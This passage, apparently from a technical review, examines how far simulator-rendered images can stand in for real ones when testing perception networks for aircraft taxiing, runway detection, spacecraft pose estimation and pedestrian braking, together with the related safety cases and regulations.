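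*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes that the errors stay within a bound. It found that a controller that reacts too strongly to the estimated offset can over-correct and leave the runway, while a better-tuned controller stays safe under the same bound. "Safe" here means less than 10 metres from the centreline, a much looser limit than Boeing's.

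X-Plane remains a common source of images for this work. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses 8-by-16-pixel images from X-Plane 11. It considers an attacker who alters the images, and adds a filter that corrects the steering to keep the aircraft on the runway.

### Evidence from real aircraft

Neither Fremont and colleagues nor Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues reports any runs on a real aircraft, and Byun and colleagues stopped before testing TaxiNet with generated images. The problem at the crossing probably exists outside the simulator, because the airport map shows that the runways cross, although the real markings may look different. The shadow problem depends more on the rendering, because X-Plane can place the shadow correctly but make it too dark or too sharp.

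The simulator images could be checked directly against real ones without having the network steer. The public images show runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, so a pilot could taxi a Cessna with a wing camera along that runway on a clear afternoon while GPS recorded the plane's position. Engineers could then render the same positions and times in X-Plane, run the network on both sets of images and compare its errors.

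Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California. Boeing (2025) says that the pilots were largely hands-off while the aircraft followed digital instructions and steered with the help of sensors. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the system as based on machine learning and part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Boeing says the project's perception software detects and classifies objects and markings, which is a broader task than estimating an offset and a heading. Boeing's account of the tests gives no error rates and does not mention TaxiNet, so it is not evidence for or against the failures found in X-Plane.

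## Runway approaches and spacecraft: synthetic images where real ones are scarce

Landing images are harder to collect than taxiing images because they require a flight, and someone must then mark the runway in each one. Real images of satellites are even harder to get. According to *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), it is impractical to collect images in space together with the target's exact position and orientation. Researchers in both fields therefore often train and test their networks on rendered images.

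Landing needs a detector, and a spacecraft network estimates pose, the position and orientation of another satellite relative to the camera. Neither task is strictly classification, but the methods for producing labels also matter for classifiers, as does whether a network's confidence remains reliable on real images.

### Positions inside an approach cone

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public collection of runway images that comes with the program for generating more. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) describe each camera position with six numbers: the distance to the runway, the angle to the left or right of its centreline, the angle above the runway, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. The permitted ranges form a cone that widens with distance from the runway.

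Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, revised the cone because the first one led to unrealistic landings.

| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 148 to 5,556 m | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Angle to the side | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Angle above the runway | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | up to 10° | up to 18.5° close in, 24° farther out |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
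| Roll | up to 10° | up to 10° close in, 30° farther out |

Only the sideways angle of the cone is narrower in LARD 2.0, although the paper describes the cone as tighter. The change at the near end is more useful. LARD measures distance from the aiming point, which lies 300 metres past the start of the runway. At the near end of LARD's cone, 148 metres from that point, an aircraft has already flown over the two near corners of the runway, although the task requires the whole runway to be in the picture. LARD 2.0 removes this contradiction by measuring from the start of the runway and stopping 280 metres before it.

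The two versions also sample the cone differently. Ducoffe and colleagues add random deviations to the middle of each range, so most of their images show a nearly ideal approach. Bougacha and colleagues draw all values within a range with equal probability, which gives the edges of the cone as much weight as the middle. Neither method reflects how often pilots fly each kind of approach, but the newer generator accepts recorded flight paths, which would allow a more realistic mix.

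LARD generates its images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the Earth from satellite photographs. The images therefore show real places from viewpoints that no camera had to reach. Google does not disclose how the tool combines the photographs or adapts them to the requested time of day, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this may introduce biases. They also limit the task to clear daylight and to runways with the usual stripes at the start, so a good score on LARD is not evidence of how a model would perform in fog or at night.

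### Projecting the corners of a runway

The label gives the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. A person enters the corners' geographic coordinates once, and the software computes where they appear in every image of that runway. It converts the coordinates into distances from the camera, accounting for the camera's rotation, and then projects them onto the image.

This example takes its picture size (1,024 by 1,024 pixels) and field of view (60 degrees) from a LARD 2.0 scenario file. The invented runway is 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, and starts 1,000 metres ahead of the camera. The camera is 68 metres above the ground, which puts it on a descent path of about 3 degrees. It points straight along the centreline and is level, so no rotation is necessary.

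The focal length in pixels is

f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887

For a corner that lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead,

column = 512 + f · X / Z

row = 512 + f · Y / Z

| Corner | X | Y | Z | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near left | −22.5 | 68 | 1,000 | 492 | 572 |
| Near right | 22.5 | 68 | 1,000 | 532 | 572 |
| Far left | −22.5 | 68 | 4,000 | 507 | 527 |
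| Far right | 22.5 | 68 | 4,000 | 517 | 527 |

The box around the runway is 40 pixels wide and 45 high, spanning columns 492 to 532 and rows 527 to 572. If the nose pointed 5 degrees down, the runway would appear about 77 pixels higher in the image. From 6,000 metres away on the same descent path, the box would measure about 7 by 16 pixels.

An error in the stored coordinates shifts the label in every image. If a corner is 3 metres off to the side, its label in the example moves 2.7 pixels, or 7% of the runway's apparent width. This became a practical problem in LARD 2.0, which renders the same scenes with five programs: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The same coordinates do not always mark the same spot in all five, and Bougacha and colleagues found that a difference of a few metres makes a label unusable.

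They therefore measured the corners separately in each program. They placed a virtual camera above the start of each runway, facing straight down, and discarded pictures with missing or unclear markings. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures found the stripes, and the team calculated the corner coordinates from its bounding boxes by reversing the projection. The labels in the final dataset depend on another neural network's accuracy, unlike labels for scenes where the engine places each object itself.

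### Detectors on familiar and unfamiliar renderings

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 images, and the training and test images come from different airports. A YOLOv8 detector trained on all five sources reached an average precision of 0.967 when a predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union, was at least 0.5. Averaged over that threshold and stricter ones, the score was 0.697. Small boxes probably account for part of the drop, because shifting a 7-by-16-pixel box sideways by one pixel reduces its overlap with the true box from 1 to 0.75.

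At a large airport with several runways, an aircraft is usually on the approach to only one or two. The software labels each runway in view whose cone contains the aircraft. It also marks runways in a margin just outside the permitted ranges. Bougacha and colleagues trained a second detector that included the runways in the margin. It scored 0.870 on the original list of runways, because finding a runway in the margin counted as a false alarm. When they let the scoring program accept whichever margin runways gave each detector its best result, the two scored 0.965 and 0.969, so nearly all of the ten-point difference came from the definition of a correct answer.

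Another experiment compared detectors trained on different combinations of the five sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane but poorly on the other four sources, so results from studies that use only X-Plane, including most work on TaxiNet, may not carry over to other images. Google Earth was the best single source, perhaps because its images combine satellite photographs with 3D buildings. Training on all five sources gave the best average, and detectors trained on four did almost as well, even on the source left out.

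This last result is encouraging, because a real camera is also a source that the detector was not trained on. But all five sources are computer renderings, and three of them drape satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. A network can learn to handle the differences among them and still perform badly on images with windscreen reflections or taken through a dirty lens.

### A hundred photographs of real landings

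The original LARD includes 103 real images from internet landing videos, most of them filmed from the cockpit, with the runway corners marked by hand. Some of the images show five runways that also appear in the synthetic training set. Testers can use these to compare results on renderings and photographs of the same runway, which rules out an unfamiliar runway as the cause of any difference, though weather and camera position may still differ.

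Published scores on these photographs are much less informative than scores on the synthetic images. Ducoffe and colleagues released the images without testing a detector. Bougacha and colleagues tested their detector only on synthetic images, although they mention that another detector, YOLO-RWY, achieved significant gains on both the synthetic and the real parts of LARD. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) measured its detectors' precision on synthetic validation images and took its remaining test images from a mixed set of 2,315. Only about 4% of that set are photographs, so they have very little effect on the combined result.

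Even a separate score would be imprecise. If a detector found the runway in 95 of the 103 photographs, its true success rate on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Several photographs of the same runway are also not fully independent evidence.

Real approach images exist in larger numbers, but companies own them. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, trained an Airbus detector on 6,730 photographs from 230 approaches to 95 airports. They were taken in different weather and at different times of day, including night, up to a kilometre past the start of the runway. On average, only 3.4 of the runway's 4 corners are visible, because the near ones leave the picture late in the approach. A system that calculates the aircraft's position from the corners can fail then, so Fritsch and colleagues also train the network to predict the runway's edges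 and centreline, of which 4.7 out of 5 are visible on average.

LARD could not have revealed this weakness because its task excludes runways that are partly outside the picture, though its generator could easily produce such images. Airbus researchers helped create LARD, so the company could test a detector trained on synthetic images against thousands of its own photographs.

### A satellite under two kinds of light

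A spacecraft that removes debris or repairs a satellite has to work out its target's pose from camera images as it approaches. *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Rendezvous Using Neural Networks* (2019) introduced SPEED, an image dataset for this task, showing Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission. According to *Computer vision tasks for intelligent aerospace missions* (2024), SPEED contains 15,000 synthetic images and 300 real photographs. The photographs show a mock-up of Tango in a laboratory at Stanford University. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) explains that the synthetic images copy the properties of the laboratory camera, so differences in lens or resolution should have little effect on comparisons between the synthetic and real images.

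The 2019 challenge, which the university organised with the European Space Agency, scored each estimate as

S = ‖t̂ − t‖ / ‖t‖ + rotation error in radians

where t is the true position and t̂ the estimate. If a network misplaces a satellite 10 metres away by half a metre and gets its orientation wrong by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the score is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Lower is better. The table shows average scores for four of the top ten teams.

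| Place | Rendered images | Photographs of the mock-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.3752 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 0.0215 | 0.1140 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.0571 | 0.1555 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.8859 | 4.2418 | 4.8 |

The organisers ranked teams by their results on rendered images. On the photographs, the winning network's errors were more than three times as large as the runner-up's, so anyone using the official ranking to choose between the two for a mission would have picked the worse one.

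The ratio between a network's scores on photographs and on renderings is also a poor guide. The tenth-placed network lost less accuracy than the winner in relative terms, but only because it was already inaccurate on renderings. Its errors on photographs were eleven times the winner's. A tester should therefore report both scores, not only their ratio.

Researchers could not learn much about why the networks failed from three hundred photographs with a limited range of poses and lighting. In 2021, Park and colleagues released SPEED+, which has nearly 60,000 rendered images and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mock-up. The laboratory took 6,740 of the photographs using light boxes, whose soft light resembles sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the other 2,791 using a sun lamp, whose parallel rays cast hard shadows. Engineers call such pictures hardware-in-the-loop images, because a physical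 camera and object replace part of the simulation.

### What more training data did not repair

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines which improvements on SPEED+'s renderings carry over to its photographs. Dolgov deliberately kept the network simple, training ResNet-50, a general image network, to return a pose. The table shows the average rotation error in degrees. Random guessing would give about 126.

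| Training | Rendered | Light box | Sun lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 images, only the output layers trained | 95 | 112 | 117 |
| 28,000 images and richer features, only the output layers trained | 59 | 101 | 114 |
| The same images, last stage of ResNet-50 trained too | 18 | 67 | 88 |
| The same, with randomly altered brightness, blur and noise | 18 | 57 | 84 |

More images and richer features reduced the error on renderings by 36 degrees, but the error under the sun lamp by only 3. Testing only on rendered images would have greatly overstated the improvement. Training the last stage of the network helped much more on the photographs. Randomly altering the training images then improved the results under the light box in all three repetitions of the experiment, but worsened them under the sun lamp in one of the three.

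Dolgov attributes the remaining errors to how the renderer treats light. It shades foil and metal with a simple formula, so it lacks the bright reflections and hard shadows that the lamp produces. It also does not reproduce saturation, which occurs when pixels receive so much light that they turn pure white and lose all detail. About 2.8% of pixels in the sun-lamp photographs are saturated, compared with 0.08% in the light-box photographs and 0.07% in the renderings.

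However, the experiments do not separate these effects. Dolgov did not render the same poses with and without reflections, whereas the taxiing study made this kind of comparison with X-Plane's shadows. The random alterations raised the share of saturated pixels to 2.0%, close to that of the sun-lamp photographs, but brought no reliable benefit. This may be because they added soft bright patches in arbitrary places, whereas real glare follows the shape of the satellite. Dolgov also infers that geometry is not the cause because the distances and poses are similar in all three sets, but the 3D model and the mock-up could still differ slightly in shape.

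The network's uncertainty estimates were even less reliable on photographs than its pose estimates. Dolgov used 1,000 further rendered images to find the angle within which 90% of the rotation errors fell. For the network with the retrained last stage, this limit was about 0.5 radians (29 degrees). Errors stayed within it on about 90% of other rendered images, as intended, but on only 21 to 27% of the light-box photographs and 9 to 13% of the sun-lamp photographs. To reach 90% under the sun lamp, the limit would have to be about 2.8 radians, which includes 78% of all possible orientations and is useless for navigation.

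The study that tested runway detectors on LARD's mixed set uses the same family of methods, known as conformal prediction. A guarantee that holds for 90% of all images in such a set could still fail on every photograph if it held for 94% of the synthetic images. A classifier's confidence scores also need a separate check on real images.

### How later methods use the photographs

Lower errors than Dolgov's are possible on SPEED+. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) presents SPNv2, a network that learns several related tasks at once, such as finding the satellite's outline. It trains only on renderings, then refines itself on images from the new setting without using their labels. Dolgov writes that SPNv2 closes far more of the gap than the simple network does.

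*Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes an entry for a second challenge, which used SPEED+. Its network estimates poses for the unlabelled photographs and is then trained further, treating the reliable estimates as correct labels. *SPIN* (2024) focuses on the simulator instead and reports that its more realistic renderings leave a smaller gap than earlier synthetic datasets.

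Refining a network on photographs is reasonable for a mission, since the spacecraft will have unlabelled images of its target once it arrives. But if a network adapts to the sun lamp before the laboratory test, a good score shows that it can adapt, not how well it would do in its first minutes near a satellite, before it had any images to adapt to. Dolgov tried a simple form of adaptation that recalculates some internal averages from unlabelled photographs. It reduced the sun-lamp error by about 9 degrees on average, but the 90% limit still held in only 11 to 20% of cases.

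### From the laboratory to orbit

Images of a mock-up contain real reflections and sensor noise, and the laboratory can measure the mock-up's true pose. Neither a simulator nor a flight can provide both. A failure that appears in these images but not in the rendered ones is good evidence of a flaw in the simulator, and engineers can find it without losing a mission.

The laboratory still differs from orbit. A half-scale model at 5 metres fills as much of the picture as the full-size satellite at 10 metres, but the camera has to focus at a different distance. The lamp only approximates sunlight, and surfaces that have spent years in space may reflect light differently from new foil. In orbit, direct sunlight and light from the Earth can fall on a satellite at once, but SPEED+ covers them separately.

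The effect of these differences is largely unknown, because the labelled flight images needed to measure the second gap are missing. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* compares the brightness values of a real PRISMA image with those of two synthetic ones. This is a useful check on exposure, but similar images do not guarantee similar errors. As a rough indication, changing only the lighting between the two lamps in the laboratory altered the simple network's error by about 20 degrees, so a further change of similar size between laboratory and orbit would not be surprising.

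### What aviation authorities ask for

No published standard yet specifies what share of an aircraft maker's evidence may come from synthetic images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in general. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) asks applicants how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions within the system's declared operational domain. The paper does not mention synthetic images.

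LARD documents well how its images were chosen, using the approach cone, and how they were labelled, using the projection. But 103 photographs are not enough to establish whether the images represent what an aircraft's camera would see.

The paper also discusses AI-based tools that organisations use in their work. EASA wants such a tool to be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on its output and nobody checks that output independently. This could affect image generators, and diffusion models that repaint test images would raise the same issue. By the same reasoning, a company that used LARD 2.0's labels as safety evidence would have to check the corner coordinates independently or qualify the detector that produced them.

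EASA's guidance comes in two forms, and neither is final:

- The concept papers set out technical guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works together with them. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, which adds advanced automation and further AI techniques, and the agency (EASA, 2026) took comments until 12 August.
- The rulemaking began with a notice of 10 November 2025, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper lists only the first.

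An industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in June 2027.

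## Pedestrian braking: simulator results as evidence in a safety case

Carmakers also have to decide how much weight to give simulated images as evidence. They present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians.

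SMIRK runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image and rejects it if it looks too unlike the training data, much as SelfOracle does. A few hand-written rules then check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power. The braking decision depends on classifying an object as a pedestrian or something else, although the detector also draws boxes and so is not strictly a classifier.

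### From two hazards to the data

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the argument into six stages and requires 34 documents. The argument starts from two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

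The next step limits the claim to SMIRK's operational design domain, which is a single-lane country road through green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Borg and colleagues kept the domain this small so that they could finish the argument.

From the hazards and the domain they derived requirements for the detector, and from those a list of requirements for the data, under four headings:

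- Relevant: every image shows a road in the domain, from the position of the car's camera.
- Complete: the images cover all types of pedestrian in the domain, all angles of an upright body and distances from 10 to 100 metres.
- Balanced: men, women and children all appear, as do objects that are not pedestrians.
- Accurate: each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension.

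A script then generated the data. A pedestrian either crosses from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, or walks along the road towards or away from the car, at one of four speeds and seven sideways offsets. That makes (2 × 4 × 7 × 10) + (2 × 4 × 7) = 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, or 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

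The team split the data by pedestrian figure, so none of the test figures appeared in the training data. The training figures were a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran the final test, which used a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

### Requirements and slices

The final test covered 208,884 images. The table gives the results for four requirements in percent.

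| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row does not support this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the test report used a limit of 3%. Neither version meets all four requirements under the written limits. The detector alone fails on false detections, and adding the autoencoder fixes that but pushes the missed sequences over the limit.

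The percentages in the first row understate SMIRK's performance because the total includes nearly 5,900 images without a pedestrian. The complete system found 98.0% of the images with a pedestrian.

The team also reported results for slices of the data, to see whether a good average hid poor performance on any slice. The percentages of missed pedestrians below come from the published counts.

| Slice | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
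|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partly outside the picture | 16.0 | 21.9 |
| Running | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Walking | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Men | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Women | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Children | 6.1 | 6.4 |

The paper discusses the missed children at length, although nearly all of those misses happened beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. It includes less discussion of the men. The autoencoder rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. All of them were within 50 metres, and 2,546 (92%) showed a man.

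"Men" here means a single figure, the road worker. Perhaps the autoencoder rejected him because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The slice was meant to check fairness between men and women, but with only one figure of each sex, it cannot separate the effect of sex from that of clothing. The result still matters for safety because a car on a country road may well meet road workers. SMIRK also never reconsiders an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, so a single rejection could prevent braking altogether.

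### Whole drives

The team also ran SMIRK in complete scenarios. Those with pedestrians varied in starting position, distance, appearance, speed, direction and car speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. The team picked 25 of them using pairwise testing, which is meant to include every pair of parameter values at least once. However, six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. For example, the published list has no stationary road worker.

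SMIRK started braking in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting a pedestrian who started 15 metres away. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. They had about a second before impact, and hard braking for that long should normally slow a car by much more than 0.01 metres per second. The radar may have reported her late or the simulated brakes may have responded slowly, but the paper does not give the cause. Both runs count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

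SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. It also passed repeats of the scenarios with small random changes. The road worker appears in four of the original scenarios, and so in eight runs including the repeats. If the autoencoder rejected him on the decisive image in 3.8% of runs, there would still be about a 73% chance that all eight runs pass.

### Why the claim stops at the simulator

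The safety case includes the claim that the test platform is representative of the platform on which SMIRK will operate. This is trivially true because both are Pro-SiVIC. It would be the hardest claim in the argument to justify for a real car, and none of the results above would support it.

The simulator also determined what the data had to cover. Borg and colleagues took the types of pedestrian in the domain from Pro-SiVIC's catalogue of objects, which contains no girls and no female road workers. Completeness with respect to this catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the data represent the people on a Swedish country road. The objects that SMIRK must not brake for are even less varied. Scenes contain only what the script puts in them, and it included no deer, post boxes or plastic bags, so SMIRK never had to ignore them.

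The radar is also simplified. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, and the team warns that more detailed signatures might have changed the results. They also say that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

The safety case is still useful as a worked example. Because its data and code are public, outsiders can find problems like the one with the road worker, which they could not do with a carmaker's private safety case.

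### The same search in two simulators

Even a claim about simulated roads may depend on which simulator the engineers use. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* by running the same search on PeVi in two commercial simulators, Pro-SiVIC and PreScan. PeVi is an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, and SMIRK's design is based on it.

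The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. NSGA-II varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. It minimised the distance between the car and the pedestrian, the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area, and the time to collision. In each simulator, forty 150-minute runs produced 400 scenarios. All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

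The totals were almost the same, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

| | PreScan scenarios, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the original simulator | 229 | 236 |
| Still violations | 78 (34.1%) | 212 (89.8%) |
| Still a close call, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
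| No longer a close call | 106 | 24 |
| Originally detected, now a violation | 38 of 171 | 0 of 164 |

An engineer who had used only PreScan would have reported 229 violations, about two thirds of which do not occur in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 cases the main reason for the difference was that the car and the pedestrian moved differently and so never came close, rather than the images. In 83 others PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator but not in the other.

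The results do not show which simulator is closer to reality. The 89.8% does not establish that Pro-SiVIC is more realistic, because PreScan might make detection harder in the situations that the Pro-SiVIC search found. Each search also optimises against its own simulator, so it can select scenarios that depend on a quirk in how that simulator moves people or models sensors.

The explanations for the violations also differed between the simulators. A decision tree trained on the PreScan results linked violations mainly to car speeds above about 68 km/h, while one trained on the Pro-SiVIC results linked them to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition that held in both simulators was that every generated scenario with a car speed of at least 72 km/h was a violation. Rules like SEDE's, which describe failures in terms of simulator settings, could also vary with the simulator.

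Some of the disagreement may come from the setup. PreScan's pedestrian was a man, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman with a different running style. PeVi received only about four in five of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so the team repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times to compensate. They had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, so a busier street could well produce larger differences.

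They recommend using more than one simulator and relying mainly on results that hold in several. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives some support for this. It tested a lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures on which both agreed. This predicted the network's failures on a digital twin better than either simulator did alone. But a digital twin is itself a simulation, and two simulators can agree because they share a mistake. Agreement is still a reason to trust a result more. If the simulators disagree, at least one of them is wrong about that scenario.

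### What the road-vehicle rules ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a person in unusual clothes. (The ISO/PAS 21448 mentioned earlier was its preliminary version.) In Borg and colleagues' outline of the process in the SMIRK paper, engineers identify each hazard, judge its consequences and look for its triggering conditions, the circumstances that set it off. If the system's response to a condition is unacceptable, they change the system or restrict its use. They then verify that the system handles the known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones to estimate the remaining risk.

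Simulation can help with both, and the preliminary version lists simulation of selected scenarios among its methods. Under this process, SMIRK's road worker would be a possible triggering condition. Engineers would have to find out whether his clothes caused the rejections, and then retrain the autoencoder or show that the remaining risk was small enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It was still in preparation when the SMIRK paper appeared, and was published in December 2024. It extends the safety argument to matters such as the training data and the evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. The SMIRK team had to work these out with AMLAS.

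Laws on automated vehicles address the simulator more directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how fully automated vehicles get approval in the European Union. It includes principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the software around it, when a manufacturer uses it to validate an automated driving system.

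The United Nations has written similar rules for a larger group of countries. In June 2026 its vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts:

- A global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An amendment put to the vote with it makes manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.
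- A UN Regulation, which is to have the number 185, governs the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. It was not yet in force in early October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

Neither text would apply to SMIRK, since the new framework does not cover assisted systems. However, the United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which support a driver who remains responsible, also has a section on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

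### How a credibility assessment works

A credibility assessment determines whether a simulator is good enough for one particular use. The steps below follow common engineering practice and use invented figures for a pedestrian braking system.

1. Scope. The engineers state which results they need and under which conditions. Here they want the gap between car and pedestrian after braking, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 70 km/h. They also list known limitations, such as a single radar signature for everybody, and consider how much harm a wrong result could do.
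2. Verification. They check that the software calculates its own models correctly. Halving the time step should hardly change the gap, and no data should go missing between programs. The lost messages in the PeVi experiment are the kind of fault that this step should find.
3. Validation. They repeat some scenarios physically and compare the results. In 25 track runs with a dummy, the car stops on average 2 metres closer to the dummy than in the matching simulations. The differences have a standard deviation of 3 metres.
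4. Uncertainty. They apply this error to the simulated results. If a simulated car stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian, the expected real gap is 4 − 2 = 2 metres. With normally distributed differences, the real car would hit the pedestrian about 25% of the time. To bring this down to 1%, the simulated gap has to be 2 + 2.33 × 3 ≈ 9 metres.

The average difference of 2 metres is uncertain by about 3 / √25 = 0.6 metres, so a careful engineer would ask for somewhat more than 9.

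A simulated result can therefore count as a pass or remain unresolved, depending on the validation. SMIRK avoided 23 collisions, three of them with a gap of 4 metres or less. These three are successes in Pro-SiVIC, but given the errors in this example, they would be among the first scenarios to repeat on a track.

The comparison also has to include the network's outputs, because a simulator can reproduce the braking distance exactly and still render a road worker who is easier to recognise than a real one.

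### The circularity objection

The practical case for simulators is strong. Testers cannot ask a child to run in front of a car travelling at 58 km/h, and waiting for this to happen in real traffic would be even less acceptable. Simulators also provide exact labels. SMIRK's median error in locating pedestrians was 1 centimetre, which the team could measure only because the simulator provided each pedestrian's exact position.

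But engineers use a simulator because they lack real data on dangerous or rare situations, and without that data they can't check whether the simulator represents those situations accurately. The simulator is therefore unvalidated for the situations where they rely on it. If they had the data to validate it, they could test the system on that data directly.

This matters more in a safety case than in a search for failures, because engineers can check failures on a track, while a safety case relies mostly on passes. SMIRK's safety case includes passes in thousands of scenarios, too many to repeat on a track.

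Repeating a random sample may be enough, because validating a simulator takes less data than replacing it. Suppose 6% of 10,000 simulated tests end in failure. Engineers repeat 100 of them on a track, chosen at random, and 8 fail. In simulation, 10 of the same 100 had failed, so the sample was harder than average. A corrected estimate of the real failure rate is

8% − (10% − 6%) = 4%.

Statisticians call this a control variate. It requires simulated and real results to rise and fall together, but the simulator need not be accurate, because the track tests correct its average error. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, and the engineers give the correction in brackets its best weight, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with track tests alone. With ρ = 0.9, 100 track tests are as informative as about 526 without a simulator. The equivalent is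 133 tests with ρ = 0.5 and only 101 with ρ = 0.1. The results for the small robot that followed coloured tape give a ρ of about 0.53, equivalent to 139 tests. The objection is therefore nearly right for a weak simulator, because almost all the information still comes from the real tests.

The calculation also assumes that the track tests are a random sample of all the conditions in the claim. Dummies let engineers include many dangerous scenarios in that sample, as in the Apollo tests, although the network may respond differently to a dummy than to a person. Engineers can't include conditions they cannot reproduce, but they can still check parts of the simulator separately, for example by measuring how headlights illuminate a coat or how tyres grip a wet road. These checks make a simulated rainy night more believable, but they don't test how the network responds when rain, glare and a dark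 coat occur together. A team extending SMIRK's claim from clear days to nights would need at least some night photographs.
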